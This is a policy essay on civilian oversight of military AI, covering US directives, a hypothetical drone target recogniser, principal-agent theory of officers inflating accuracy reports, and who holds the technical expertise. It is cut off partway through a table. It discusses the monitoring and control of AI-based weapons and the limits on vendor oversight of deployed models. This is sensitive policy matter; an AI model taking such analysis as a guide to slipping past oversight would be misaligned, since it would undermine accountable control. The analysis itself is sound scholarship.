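# Civilian control of military AI when the experts are in the armed forces

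## What does civilian control mean when armed forces adopt AI?

Civilian control of the military is the rule that elected leaders and the civilians they appoint, not officers, have the final say over the armed forces. In a democracy, that includes whether to go to war, how much to spend, which weapons to buy and what limits to put on their use. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now part of all these decisions. Armed forces use it to find objects in drone footage, rank possible targets, schedule repairs and, in some weapons, pick a target and strike it. Ministers and legislators must approve, fund and limit such systems, yet few of them know enough to judge whether one works, so they usually ask the armed service that wants it.

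In *Civil–Military Relations in Democracy*, the political scientist Risa Brooks treats civilian control as a process of oversight, made up of the routine dealings through which civilians examine what the military plans, buys and does. Officers in established democracies rarely defy orders, but she calls it a misunderstanding to conclude from this that control is safe. On her account, a minister who signs whatever the staff proposes has authority but exercises little control. She adds that very few democracies have fully developed such oversight. One reason is that officers study military affairs at set points in their careers, while civilians have no comparable schooling.

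Civilians cannot make up for missing knowledge by being suspicious of officers. Brooks cites Anit Mukherjee's study of India, where civil servants were firmly in charge but discounted what officers knew, which harmed procurement and defence planning. Scholars' theories about how to control experts one depends on all start from the practical question of who the civilians are and when they get to decide.

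### The civilians

Elected leaders hold final authority and the accountability that goes with it. The most senior is the head of government. In the United States that is the president, who signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026. It orders national security agencies to speed up their use of AI, and it gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The defence minister, called the secretary of defense in the United States, ranks next, followed by political appointees such as deputy and under secretaries, who are responsible for most of the approvals described later. Career civil servants draft policy, manage contracts and stay on when governments change.

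Legislators fund the armed forces and can attach conditions to the money. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Congress put nearly two dozen AI provisions into the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, including one that requires a standard way to assess the AI models the department uses. Legislators can also question the department directly. In June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to it about the coming rewrite of the directive, asking among other things how it would prevent autonomous weapons from firing on American troops. He wanted answers within the month, but the department does not have to answer a letter from one senator.

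The department has two names. President Trump's order of September 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring the United States Department of War* (2025), allows "Department of War" as a secondary title but keeps "Department of Defense" as the statutory name until the law changes. In July 2026, the House of Representatives voted 216 to 212 for a bill that would change the statutory name, as Freking reported in *House votes to adopt Department of War renaming in annual defense bill* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) still used "Department of Defense" in its draft spending bill that November.

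Deciding where accountability for AI should sit is also a matter of policy. The president's memorandum places it in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. This is compatible with civilian control because civilians head that chain, but much then depends on how closely those few civilians supervise the military's use of AI.

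### Kinds of military AI

They have many uses of AI to examine. Officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, that the department had reported 378 AI "use cases" as of February 2026. GAO published the figure in its October 2026 audit, *Artificial Intelligence*. A use case is a specific scenario in which someone employs AI, so the count gives a sense of how widely the department uses AI, but not of how much it spends or how dangerous the uses are. The department also defines AI broadly, as the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence.

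Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that such a broad term harms policy debates, because an objection to one kind of system often doesn't apply to another. They recommend naming the particular system and its use. A minister needs to know mostly different things about software that predicts when an engine will need repair and software that proposes people to kill. Four kinds of system matter most for civilian control.

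A recognition model is software that developers train on examples until it can detect and label things in images, video or sound. The best-known American case is Maven, a project begun in 2017. According to GAO, it identifies objects and unusual activity in imagery in near real time. A recognition model makes no decisions about force, but it can be a component of any of the other three kinds, and its labelling errors then carry over into that system.

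A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets or plans for a human who decides. Wood and colleagues describe two that Israel's armed forces use: Lavender, which scores individuals by the inferred likelihood that they pose a threat, and Gospel, which proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Public knowledge of Lavender comes mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Israel maintains that a human must approve every strike. The worry with this kind of system is more that the human will accept a recommendation without thinking, because a computer made it, than that the machine will act alone.

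The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the text of Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is one intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The word "intended" matters because, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous in service. A civilian inspecting the hardware could not tell which category such a weapon belongs to.

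Agentic AI pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own tools and information. GAO found agentic AI among the use cases it examined, while officials quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *DOW CDAO Agencies Enter Top of the Third Inning on AI's Value* described the more advanced versions as still in development. A reviewer can check a recognition model by comparing its label with the picture, but checking an agent involves many intermediate choices, any of which may be where it went wrong.

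The category also determines which civilians see a system at all. Directive 3000.09 leaves out unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities and anything that is not a weapon system, so software that drafts target lists can reach a headquarters without the reviews an autonomous missile must pass. The House Armed Services Committee wants to narrow that gap by extending the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change".

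### One system from need to update

Suppose the US Army wants a target recogniser, a model that picks out armoured vehicles in the camera feed of a small armed drone. The army tells its civilian leaders that the recogniser is 95% accurate, that it stays under human control, and that it is necessary because a rival has one. The rules in the 2023 text of the directive would apply.

A project begins with a statement of need, and officers write most of it. Commanders pass their priorities up through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, who assesses the requirement. Civilian leaders can leave the project out of the budget they propose, and Congress can decline to fund it. Civilians can also press for faster adoption, as the president did in June 2026 when he told agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Research can begin with few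 formalities. According to Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official quoted in Breaking Defense (2023), the directive does not cover laboratory work and field experiments. The army may therefore have a working prototype, and people attached to it, before a political appointee has to sign anything.

The terms of the contract then determine much of what civilians can find out later. If the company keeps the test data, nobody in government can recheck the 95%. In a separate review of AI purchases, GAO found that the Defense Department and three other agencies were not prepared to share lessons on matters such as data rights and testing requirements, because their policies did not require them to collect any. Contracts can also limit how the military uses AI. In early 2026 the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused changes that removed safeguards against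 use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

The review a drone needs before formal development depends on whether it can select its own targets. If it will strike only vehicles that an operator has selected, it counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, though officials are supposed to document why. If it can choose a vehicle and attack it unaided, it normally needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. These three officials, two of them civilians, must verify, among other things, that the design leaves room for human judgment, that a test plan exists and that lawyers have made a preliminary review. Some defensive systems that a human supervises are exempt from senior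 review. The directive does not apply if the same recogniser is used on an unarmed scout drone.

Developers then test the system. Operational testing follows, with ordinary users under conditions close to combat. The Pentagon test office, which Congress created in 1983, approves the operational test plans for major programmes and for others designated for its oversight. These may not include a cheap drone. The office's director provides evidence for the decision but is not one of the officials whose approval the directive requires.

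Fielding means giving the system to units for real use, and the directive applies the term even to a prototype if units use it in operations. Three officials must approve again, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering, and any one of them can block fielding. They check that the system has been tested under realistic conditions, including enemy interference, that operators are trained, that the legal review is complete, and that there is a plan to monitor the system in service. In cases of "urgent military need", however, any of the officials involved in the reviews may ask the deputy secretary, another civilian appointee, to waive the reviews.

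Once the drone is in use, the most important decisions happen quickly and far from the capital. Civilian leaders choose the mission and set its broad limits. Commanders apply those limits, and they must get approval before using or modifying the weapon in a way that requires senior review. Legislators mostly learn afterwards what happened.

The last stage, updating the system after approval, hardly existed for older weapons. If the rival starts draping its vehicles in netting, the army retrains the recogniser on new pictures, which raises the question of whether it is still the system that the under secretaries approved. The directive requires a fresh review when the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those approved before. It also requires proof, before fielding, that engineers can reprogram the system quickly. Both requirements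 are sensible, but they conflict. The service that owns the drone submits it for review, so the service will usually be the first to judge whether a difference is substantial. It may ask a working group of officials for advice. This is probably the stage where a change can most easily pass without a civilian hearing of it.

### Reliability, autonomy and necessity

The army's three statements about its recogniser are different kinds of claim, and experts can settle only part of each.

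"95% accurate" is a claim about reliability. The White House defines reliability as the ability to perform as required "under given conditions", and separately defines robustness as holding up across varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended use. A score from clear summer footage bears on the former and says little about fog, netting or decoys. Even where the conditions match, a recogniser that labels 1,000 vehicles at 95% accuracy gets about 50 wrong, and the percentage does not reveal how many of those were tanks it missed and how many were tractors it called tanks. All of this is technical, and testers can measure it. Large numbers from a manufacturer deserve the same questions. Hanwha Aerospace, a South Korean firm, makes an anti-tank missile whose algorithm learned from more than 800,000 frames, which Wood and colleagues work out to be less than ten hours of film. (Developers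 presumably choose stills for variety, so running time is a crude measure, but 800,000 is no less crude.)

How many tractors a system may mistake for tanks is a political question. Under the directive, officials are to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not to zero. Testers can measure the level, but whether it is acceptable depends on what the strike is for, who lives nearby and what the country is prepared to answer for. Those are matters for people whom voters can remove. Officers can explain the risks of caution to the minister, for example that a drone that waits for confirmation may spare a tank that goes on to kill their soldiers. The minister must still decide whether to accept those risks. Technical measurements can also include political judgments. Whoever combined missed tanks and mislabelled tractors into one percentage had already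 decided, perhaps without noticing, that the two errors are equally serious.

"Under human control" is a claim about autonomy. Engineers can establish what the drone does when it loses its radio link, whether an operator can call off an attack, and how many seconds the operator has to do it. But the directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase its glossary does not define. The memorandum of 2026 defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action. A drone that chose its own targets could meet that definition if someone was watching and could step in. An army can therefore truthfully say that two very different drones are under human control, and choosing between them is a political decision about how much killing to delegate to machines.

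The claim that the drone is "necessary because a rival has one" mixes intelligence with strategy. Analysts should assess whether the rival has such a drone, whether it works, and whether a matching drone is the best answer to it (jamming might be cheaper). The government should decide whether the advantage justifies the money and the added risk of error. In practice, the army's second and third claims often appear together. American commanders quoted in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* said that humans will keep the final decision on strikes, and the same article warns that China and Russia have no qualms about handing it to machines. Civilian leaders argue this way too. The president's memorandum justifies faster adoption partly by pointing to competitors who use AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight".

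A civilian who accepts the claim of necessity can also leave the other two claims unexamined. The deputy secretary may waive the reviews for urgent military need, and in those reviews someone outside the army would have asked about the 95% and the operator's few seconds.

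## What does scholarship say about controlling experts one depends on?

Anyone outside the army who asks about the 95% figure will probably know less about the drone than the people who answer. Political scientists have studied civilians' dependence on military experts since the 1950s. Most agree that civilians should decide even when they know less than officers do, but they disagree about how closely civilians should examine officers' work before deciding.

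### Huntington, Janowitz and Cohen

The theory that officers are most likely to know comes from Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957). Huntington saw the officer corps as a profession with expertise in managing violence, its own standards and a responsibility to society. Under what he called objective control, civilians make policy and give officers wide autonomy over operations and tactics, and in return officers stay out of politics. He expected this bargain to make the armed forces politically weak and militarily strong, according to *Agency Theory*, an article that assesses how well theories of civilian control suit African democracies.

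A minister who follows Huntington would accept the army's 95% figure and decide only whether to buy the drone. But Huntington also required officers to recognise the limits of their competence, and the statistics of image recognition are not obviously part of managing violence. An officer who repeats a contractor's figure is not using the expertise to which Huntington wanted civilians to defer. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners* (Blankshain, 2020) sets out three duties that Huntington gave officers: to represent the needs of military security within government, to advise on the consequences of different choices, and to carry out decisions they may think wrong. Because the general who reports on the recogniser is also supposed to press for what the army needs, the minister has good reason to ask for the test report, though no reason to think the general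 dishonest.

The historian Richard Kohn argued that objective control keeps officers out of politics but weakens civilian control over military affairs. Jim Golby, whom Blankshain also cites, thinks Huntington gave civilians the false impression that they must trust officers by default. He believes officers must keep earning their autonomy.

The sociologist Morris Janowitz replied to Huntington in *The Professional Soldier* (1960). He thought the line between war and peace was blurring, so officers had to become politically aware and absorb many of their society's values. The law professor Rosa Brooks (2025), in *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*, adds that Janowitz saw military decisions as inherently political and wanted civilians and officers to make them together. (She is not the Risa Brooks discussed in the previous section.) On this view, the minister should put civilians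 on the recogniser's team before there is any score to report. One of them might ask why a missed tank and a mislabelled tractor count equally. But Janowitz, like Huntington, relied on officers to submit voluntarily and said little about how civilians control them from day to day, and a team that shares the minister's values can still measure the recogniser's performance badly.

Eliot Cohen's *Supreme Command* (2002) gives civilians a much larger role. Cohen studied wartime leaders such as Abraham Lincoln and Winston Churchill, who involved themselves in strategy, operations and even tactics. He called their dealings with generals an "unequal dialogue", in which both sides spoke bluntly and often, on any subject, but nobody doubted that the civilian would have the last word. A minister following this approach would ask to see the pictures that the recogniser got wrong, ask who chose the test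 vehicles, and press for detail if the answers were vague.

Blankshain points out that Cohen picked cases in which civilian interference turned out well. These cases show that interference need not do harm, but not that it usually helps. Cohen's method also needs a civilian who can follow the officers' answers, and it can stall at the start. Janine Davidson found that officers wait for civilians to state clear objectives, while civilians wait for officers to offer a full range of options. Something similar could easily happen with the recogniser, if the minister will not name an acceptable error rate until she knows what is achievable and the army cannot design a proper test until she names one.

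### Feaver's agency theory

Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) assumes that officers respond to incentives as well as ideals. It takes a framework that economists use for employers and employees, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent, and applies it to civilians and the military.

Voters delegate to a government, which delegates the use of force to the armed forces. Civilians and officers both want the country to be safe, but they may differ over the means. Feaver assumes that officers have three preferences of their own. They favour policies that do not risk their lives needlessly and that give them overwhelming superiority in battle, they care about honour, and they want civilians to interfere as little as possible. An army that wants an armed drone quickly fits this description well.

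Delegation creates an information asymmetry, because the agent knows more than the principal about the task and about its own conduct. Economists divide the resulting problems into adverse selection and moral hazard. Adverse selection arises when the principal chooses an agent, because every candidate has reason to look diligent. Moral hazard arises afterwards, when the principal cannot see whether the agent is doing what it agreed to do. The minister faces adverse selection when she picks someone to run the recogniser programme and moral hazard when she relies on that person's tests.

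The agent can then work or shirk. Working means doing what the civilians want, in the way they want it, with proper care. Shirking is any departure from that, even by officers who work hard. Officers who stay up all night to field a drone that the minister wanted to delay are shirking, as are officers who stall, leak to the press or slant their advice. *Agency Theory* compares officers who slant their advice to a car mechanic, who knows what is wrong with the car and earns more from an expensive repair. Feaver also asks whether civilians make the key decisions in substance or only in name.

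Civilians respond by monitoring. Feaver lists six methods, shown here with illustrations from the recogniser.

| Method | What civilians do | With the recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting delegation | Keep some decisions for themselves | The minister sets the acceptable number of mislabelled tractors |
| Incentives | Offer something officers value, such as lighter supervision | A programme with a record of accurate reports gets fewer inspections |
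| Screening and selection | Choose officers who are likely to work | The minister appoints someone who has reported bad results before |
| Fire alarms | Rely on third parties who watch the military for their own reasons | A journalist, a think tank or a rival service reveals that netting defeats the recogniser |
| Police patrols | Inspect regularly and demand reports | Auditors repeat the test every year |
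| Revoking delegation | Take back authority | A civilian agency takes over the testing |

These methods have different weaknesses. Screening can select for the wrong quality. Golby found that American presidents are more likely to appoint senior officers who share their ideology when their own party controls the Senate, and such officers may or may not be candid. Police patrols need inspectors who understand what they inspect. Fire alarms require little of the government, but they depend on an outsider who can see the problem and get the government to listen. Soldiers complain when a recogniser misses a tank, but the people who would complain when it destroys a tractor may have no way to reach the ministry.

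The last step is punishment. Feaver thinks other users of the framework are usually too quick to assume that a principal who discovers shirking will punish it. It is uncertain whether politicians will punish generals, partly because generals' readiness to die for the country gives them a moral standing that politicians lack. The options include closer monitoring, smaller budgets, forced retirement, military justice and a private or public rebuke. Some of these hurt the minister too. If she cancels the recogniser to punish a dishonest report, soldiers lose a drone that might have worked with better testing.

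### A simplified calculation

In Feaver's account, officers decide whether to obey by estimating how likely civilians are to discover shirking and punish it. If punishment always follows discovery, an officer complies when

chance of detection × penalty > gain from shirking.

Suppose the officer in charge gains 2 units of career advantage by inflating the recogniser's accuracy, and loses 10 if caught. Honesty is the better choice for the officer if the chance of detection exceeds 2 ÷ 10, or 20%. At 25%, the expected penalty is 2.5, which outweighs the gain, but at 15% it is only 1.5, so the officer does better by inflating the report. These numbers are invented, and real officers don't keep such accounts, but the calculation helps to show how technical opacity can encourage inflated reports by making detection less likely.

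To detect a false claim, auditors have to examine it and recognise what is wrong. Suppose they examine half of all programmes. With an ordinary gun, they can fire it at a target, and they spot a false accuracy figure 60% of the time. The overall chance of detection is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%, so the officers do better by being honest. With the recogniser, the auditors see a plausible score on pictures that the army selected, and they spot the problem only 30% of the time. The overall chance falls to 15%, and the officers now do better by shirking, although they are no less honest than before. To make honesty the better option again, the government would have to examine more than two-thirds of programmes, raise the penalty above 13.3, or give its auditors the test data and the skill to use it.

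Opacity also makes punishment less likely after detection. If the recogniser scores only 78% in service, the army can say that the enemy changed its netting or that the training pictures had an unnoticed quirk, and either might be true. If civilians punish only half the cases they detect, the chance of detection must double to 40%.

Harsher penalties can backfire. Rosa Brooks describes how President Trump dismissed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and a series of other senior officers in 2025, and concludes that displeasing the president now quickly ends a military career. Fear of dismissal discourages open resistance, but an officer may also fear being dismissed for truthfully reporting that a system the president wants does not work. If telling the truth would leave that officer 3 worse off, slanting the report is worth 5 instead of 2, and the chance of detection must exceed 50%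 for honesty to be the better choice.

### What AI changes

Much of the scholarly argument about AI concerns how likely civilians are to detect shirking by officers. In *Technology and Future War Will Test U.S. Civil-Military Relations* (War on the Rocks, 2018), Risa Brooks expected AI to make detection less likely. She argued that political appointees would need technical training for oversight and would struggle to test arguments that officers based on AI. Because people find it hard to explain why a machine produced a given output, the information asymmetry between officers and civilians would grow, giving officers new opportunities to shirk. Civilians would also have more reason to suspect blameless officers of hiding behind the technology. Brooks concluded that trust and rapport would matter more than ever. That is probably true, but her argument also implies that civilians would have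 less to base their trust on.

Advice can be slanted against AI as well as for it. Brooks also expected some officers to resist AI because it threatens their role. She recalled General Matthew Ridgway's campaign in the 1950s against President Eisenhower's nuclear strategy of massive retaliation, which Ridgway feared would end the military's exclusive control of the conduct of war. One branch may therefore tell a minister that the recogniser is ready when it isn't, and another may say it is useless when it works.

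Echevarria (2020), in *The New Unequal Dialogue*, regards most military advice on strategy as seasoned opinion, which is why civilians can overrule it. In 2003 the army's chief of staff, General Eric Shinseki, told senators that stabilising Iraq would take "several hundred thousand soldiers", and the Pentagon's civilian leaders dismissed the estimate. Echevarria suggests that AI analysis of past campaigns would bring such estimates closer to verifiable fact. Civilians would keep the legal right to reject them but would have little to gain by doing so, and the military would become supreme in practice.

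Echevarria expects that some civilians would buy rival analysis. He foresees an analytics arms race between the two sides, in which the firm with the best record of prediction charges accordingly. That firm would become a third party to Cohen's dialogue, and Echevarria doubts that its presence would reliably help the civilians. Small Wars Journal's *Epistemic Delegation* (2026) uses that term for a broader dependence, in which states rely on private systems to produce and interpret the knowledge behind military decisions. Hiring such experts involves the trade-off between competence and control that Kruck and Johansen describe in *The Competence-Control Tradeoff in Military AI Innovation* (2025).

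Echevarria calls his own article speculative, and its weakest point is his expectation that AI analysis will build up a track record. His model is West Point's American football team, which consults analytics before gambling on a fourth down. It succeeded in 85.7% of those attempts in 2018 and 66.7% in 2019. A football season provides many similar decisions whose results are known within seconds, whereas wars are few and differ greatly from one another. Ministers might defer to AI analysis even without such a record. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, warn that people tend to accept a computer's output (automation bias), especially when they credit the system with human judgment. If so, bad analysis could be as hard to overrule as good analysis.

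Brooks thought civilian leaders might also react in the opposite way and discount a military recommendation that baffled them. She recalled a 2016 game of Go in which Google's AlphaGo made a move so strange that its opponent, Lee Sedol, left the room to think about it. Some ministers will presumably defer to such advice and others will dismiss it, but neither reaction depends on whether the advice is right.

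Technology can also help the people who monitor. In *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, Coletta and Feaver (2006) compared limited uses of force from different technological eras. They argued that better monitoring makes officers feel they are losing autonomy, and that they respond by bargaining tacitly over how many resources the president commits to a crisis. AI gives civilians some of the same advantage. A reviewer with access can test the recogniser on a thousand pictures she chooses, but nobody can test a general's judgment that way. Part of the apparent technical opacity is therefore a lack of access, which a contract can fix.

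More recent work raises the possibility that the agent doesn't know either. INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* describes AI as becoming part of how armed forces acquire, filter and act on operational knowledge. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), which deals with civilian administration, extends the principal-agent framework to AI systems themselves and notes that officials often delegate to them on terms set by outside vendors. If the minister delegates to the army, the army to a company and the company to a trained model, the officer who briefs her may know no more than she does about why the model classifies a tractor as a tank. Feaver's theory helps a principal get information from an agent who has it, but in this case someone would first have to produce the information.

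### Honest mistakes and professional norms

The calculation does not cover an officer who sincerely believes the 95% figure. Heavier penalties won't make it more accurate and may make her slower to report doubts. Somebody independent needs to measure the system. Regular inspections can do this if the inspectors test the recogniser and don't just check whether the officer followed procedure.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment on trust in machine advice with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet tried to identify a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than that of 702 members of the public from nine countries who were similar in age and education. This is encouraging, but cadets answering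 a survey for course credit are in a very different situation from officers in combat, and the researchers say they cannot prove that military training made the difference. They also cite earlier work which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system whose accuracy is constantly high than with one whose accuracy varies. An operator may therefore check a target recogniser less carefully if it is right 95% of the time.

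In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed more senior officers, at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, in October 2023. His conjoint experiment showed them descriptions of systems with varying features and estimated how much each feature mattered. The officers trusted AI more for strategic decisions when it served non-lethal purposes, was more precise and left humans some control. Outside regulation, especially international regulation, also increased their trust, and officers who favoured congressional approval of AI trusted it more. These results do not fit well with Feaver's assumption that officers want as little interference as possible. However, the officers were judging hypothetical systems, and it is easier to welcome oversight of those than an audit of one's own programme.

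Other scholars think that professional norms restrain officers better than monitoring does. Lindsay Cohn, whose work Blankshain summarises, follows the sociologist Max Weber in ranking selfish gain as the weakest motive for obedience. Obedience is most stable when people also believe that those in charge have a right to command. *Principled Agents*, an article on the culture of the American services, argues that each service interprets ambiguous policy through its own beliefs. The army and the navy could apply a vague phrase such as "appropriate levels of human judgment" differently, and each could sincerely think it was doing what the civilians wanted.

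Feaver does not deny that norms matter. He treats honour as one of the officer's preferences, which is easy to add to the calculation: if deceiving a minister costs an officer 1 in self-respect, the gain from shirking drops from 2 to 1 and a 10% chance of detection is enough. He also concedes that civilians can punish officers only where officers accept their right to do so, and for that reason he doubts that his theory applies unchanged in countries prone to coups. (*Agency Theory* disagrees, arguing that bodies such as the African Union can do some of the monitoring and punishing.)

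Monitoring can also damage the advice that civilians need. Risa Brooks examined American planning for Iraq after the 2003 invasion, when civilians were clearly dominant but disagreed with much of the military. In Blankshain's summary, close oversight secured compliance but cut discussion short and narrowed the range of views that leaders heard. An AI programme is vulnerable to the same effect. Engineers and officers who expect every recorded doubt to become an audit finding will record fewer doubts, and those records are often the best evidence an auditor has. It seems sensible to rely on norms to encourage candour in conversation and on inspection to check the numbers, since even honourable people cannot report a mistake they have not noticed.

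### The right to be wrong

Civilians can also receive excellent advice and reject it. Feaver holds that in a democracy they have a "right to be wrong". He prefers officers who faithfully carry out a foolish policy to officers who shirk for enlightened reasons. If the minister learns that the recogniser fails in fog and lawfully orders the army to field it anyway, the officers should object strenuously and then obey. They should also obey if she refuses a drone that would have saved soldiers. The decision is hers because voters can remove her but not the generals.

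Feaver would let dissenting officers speak up in private, give their honest opinion when Congress asks for it under oath, and use those same channels to correct the record when civilians misrepresent their advice. He opposes even resigning in protest. Others would allow much more. Andrew Milburn, a Marine officer, argued that officers must disobey an order likely to harm the country, the military or their subordinates unless its benefits clearly outweigh the harm. Kohn called this an attack on military professionalism. Milburn's rule would give every officer a veto over fielding AI, because almost any weapon carries some risk of harm and reasonable people will weigh the benefits differently.

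Echevarria asks whether the military should have some veto after all if AI makes its advice much more reliable. But better analysis mainly improves the technical parts of a decision, and how many mislabelled tractors to accept is not a technical question. The minister's right to be wrong does depend on accurate information. If she approves the drone because officers inflated a figure, they have in effect made the decision, and she will have to answer for it.

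### Several principals

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* notes that the standard principal-agent model assumes a single principal who sets the terms. American officers have at least two. Mackubin Owens, also cited in Blankshain's survey, observes that the president and the secretary of defense control the use of force, while Congress controls the size, equipment and organisation of the armed forces. The president and Congress can want different things from military AI. In 2026 the president ordered agencies to adopt it faster, while a House committee sought to extend the review rules to more of it.

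According to Owens, when the branches of government disagree, the military tends to side with the one closer to its own view, though never to the point of directly disobeying the commander in chief. Deborah Avant compared the United States with Britain, whose parliamentary system divides authority differently, and found that divisions among civilians can make armed forces less responsive to pressure to adapt. An army can cite the president's order to hurry if it wants the recogniser, or the legislature's conditions if it dislikes it. Either way, it would be hard to say that the army had shirked, because it would be doing what one of its principals asked.

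A second principal also raises the chance of detection. If the president's appointees and Congress each have a 15% chance of noticing the inflated figure, and they look independently, the chance that at least one of them notices is 1 − 0.85 × 0.85, or about 28%. That is above the 20% threshold, which neither would reach alone. But the calculation assumes that whoever notices will punish. If the appointees want the drone badly enough to overlook the figure, the chance of punishment falls back to 15%. Congress would then have to act alone, and its most obvious penalty is to cut the drone's budget, which may hurt soldiers as well as the officers who misled Congress.

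## Who holds the technical expertise: armed forces, civil servants or companies?

Huntington, Cohen and Feaver all assumed that the expert is in the armed forces. That assumption fits decisions about troop numbers better than decisions about AI. An officer who briefs a minister on a target-recognition system may never have seen the images it was trained on, and may know its developers only from a sales presentation. The minister therefore has to find out who the expert is before she can question them.

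### Four kinds of knowledge

Judging a military AI system takes knowledge of how developers built the model, how it behaves in tests, how units use it and what the mission requires. One person rarely has all four. For example, an engineer may know that an image-recognition model confuses tractors with tanks because its training pictures included few tractors, but not that every farm in the area of operations has one. The commander of a unit there may know about the farms but be unaware of the gap in the training pictures.

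What each group knows about a system depends largely on who built it. The table compares a system that the armed forces build themselves, as Israel's sometimes do, with a weapon built by a contractor and a commercial frontier model. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models, and companies build them mainly for civilian customers.

| Knowledge | Built inside the forces | Contractor's weapon | Commercial frontier model |
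|---|---|---|---|
| How developers built it | Military and civil-service engineers, except for parts they bought | The contractor | The AI company |
| How it behaves in tests | The same engineers, and independent testers if there are any | The contractor, and government testers if the contract gives them the data | The AI company for general behaviour, the department and its contractors for military tasks |
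| How units use it | The units | The units, and perhaps the contractor's support staff | The units, and perhaps a contractor whose software contains the model |
| What the mission requires | Commanders and planners | Commanders and planners | Commanders and planners |

The best public evidence about frontier models comes from a lawsuit in which the AI company Anthropic challenged its exclusion from military work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), once Anthropic hands its model, Claude, to the department or a main contractor, it cannot alter the model, shut it down or read what users type. The military version scores users' prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. Before each new version goes into use, the department and cloud companies test it on prompts that mimic real tasks,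 and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests. Most of this comes from a declaration by an Anthropic executive, which the government did not rebut.

Anthropic knows how it trained Claude and where Claude fails in the company's own trials, but not what soldiers ask Claude to do. The department knows what soldiers ask, but not the details of the training or the trial results. A contractor that builds Claude into its own software may know things that neither Anthropic nor the department does, such as what instructions the software adds to a soldier's request.

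Expertise on missions and use is largely military, but expertise on how a purchased system was made generally is not. Test results are the kind of knowledge civilians can most easily obtain for themselves, because a tester needs access and statistical skill but need not have trained the model or commanded a unit.

### The Pentagon's AI workforce

Civil servants could do that testing if the department employed enough people with the skills, but nobody knows how many it has. GAO found in 2023 that the department had not defined or identified its AI workforce, meaning it had not settled which jobs count as AI work or who fills them. Without that information, the department cannot say how many people it is short of. Any figure for technical civilians who left or joined in 2025 and 2026 would also be hard to interpret, because there is no agreed total to compare it with.

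In October 2026 GAO reported that the department still had workforce problems in Responsible AI, the department's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. GAO asked the department to address them. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on similar AI matters, presumably because asking had not been enough.

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads AI policy and adoption across the department and oversees Responsible AI. It has a policy branch, a branch meant to collect lessons from across the department, and a Responsible AI Division with unfilled posts. But the CDAO mostly gives guidance. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 lines of effort and left the military services and defence agencies to find people for their share. Much of the expertise the plan depends on, if it exists, is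 therefore in the organisations whose projects need checking.

The CDAO has also moved down the hierarchy. Under guidance from December 2021, its head reported directly to the deputy secretary, the department's second most senior civilian. In August 2025 the department placed the office under the under secretary for research and engineering. An AI chief who thought the army was overselling its recogniser could once go straight to the deputy secretary, but must now go through an official whose main job is to develop new technology. The move has some justification, since an AI office probably works better near engineers and laboratories. However, under the 2023 directive, the under secretary is also one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. In 2026 the under secretary, Emil Michael, also negotiated with Anthropic and then wrote the memorandum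 that justified excluding it. One official is therefore expected both to promote new technology and to question it.

### Competence and control

A government that is short of technical staff can rely on companies, but must then control them. Johansen and Kruck (2025) argue in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* that a state cannot maximise both a firm's competence and its own control over the firm. By control they mean preventing firms from making a poor effort and from developing, using or passing on technology in ways the state does not want. A very competent firm knows things that officials do not, which makes it both valuable and hard to supervise. Closer supervision reduces the firm's value, for example by turning an inventive software company into a traditional arms maker with a single customer.

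One framework sorts methods of control into four modes, according to whether the state commands or cooperates and whether it relies on its own capacities or on rules for others. Fast technological change encourages governments to leave firms alone, while intense competition with rival powers encourages them to take charge.

| Mode of control | What the state does | Technological change | Rivalry between powers | Period in the US |
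|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative capacity-building | Pools its own capacities with those of firms | Moderate | Moderate | 1990s |
| Soft regulation | Endorses voluntary guidelines and writes few, flexible contract terms | Strong | Moderate | 2000s to mid-2010s |
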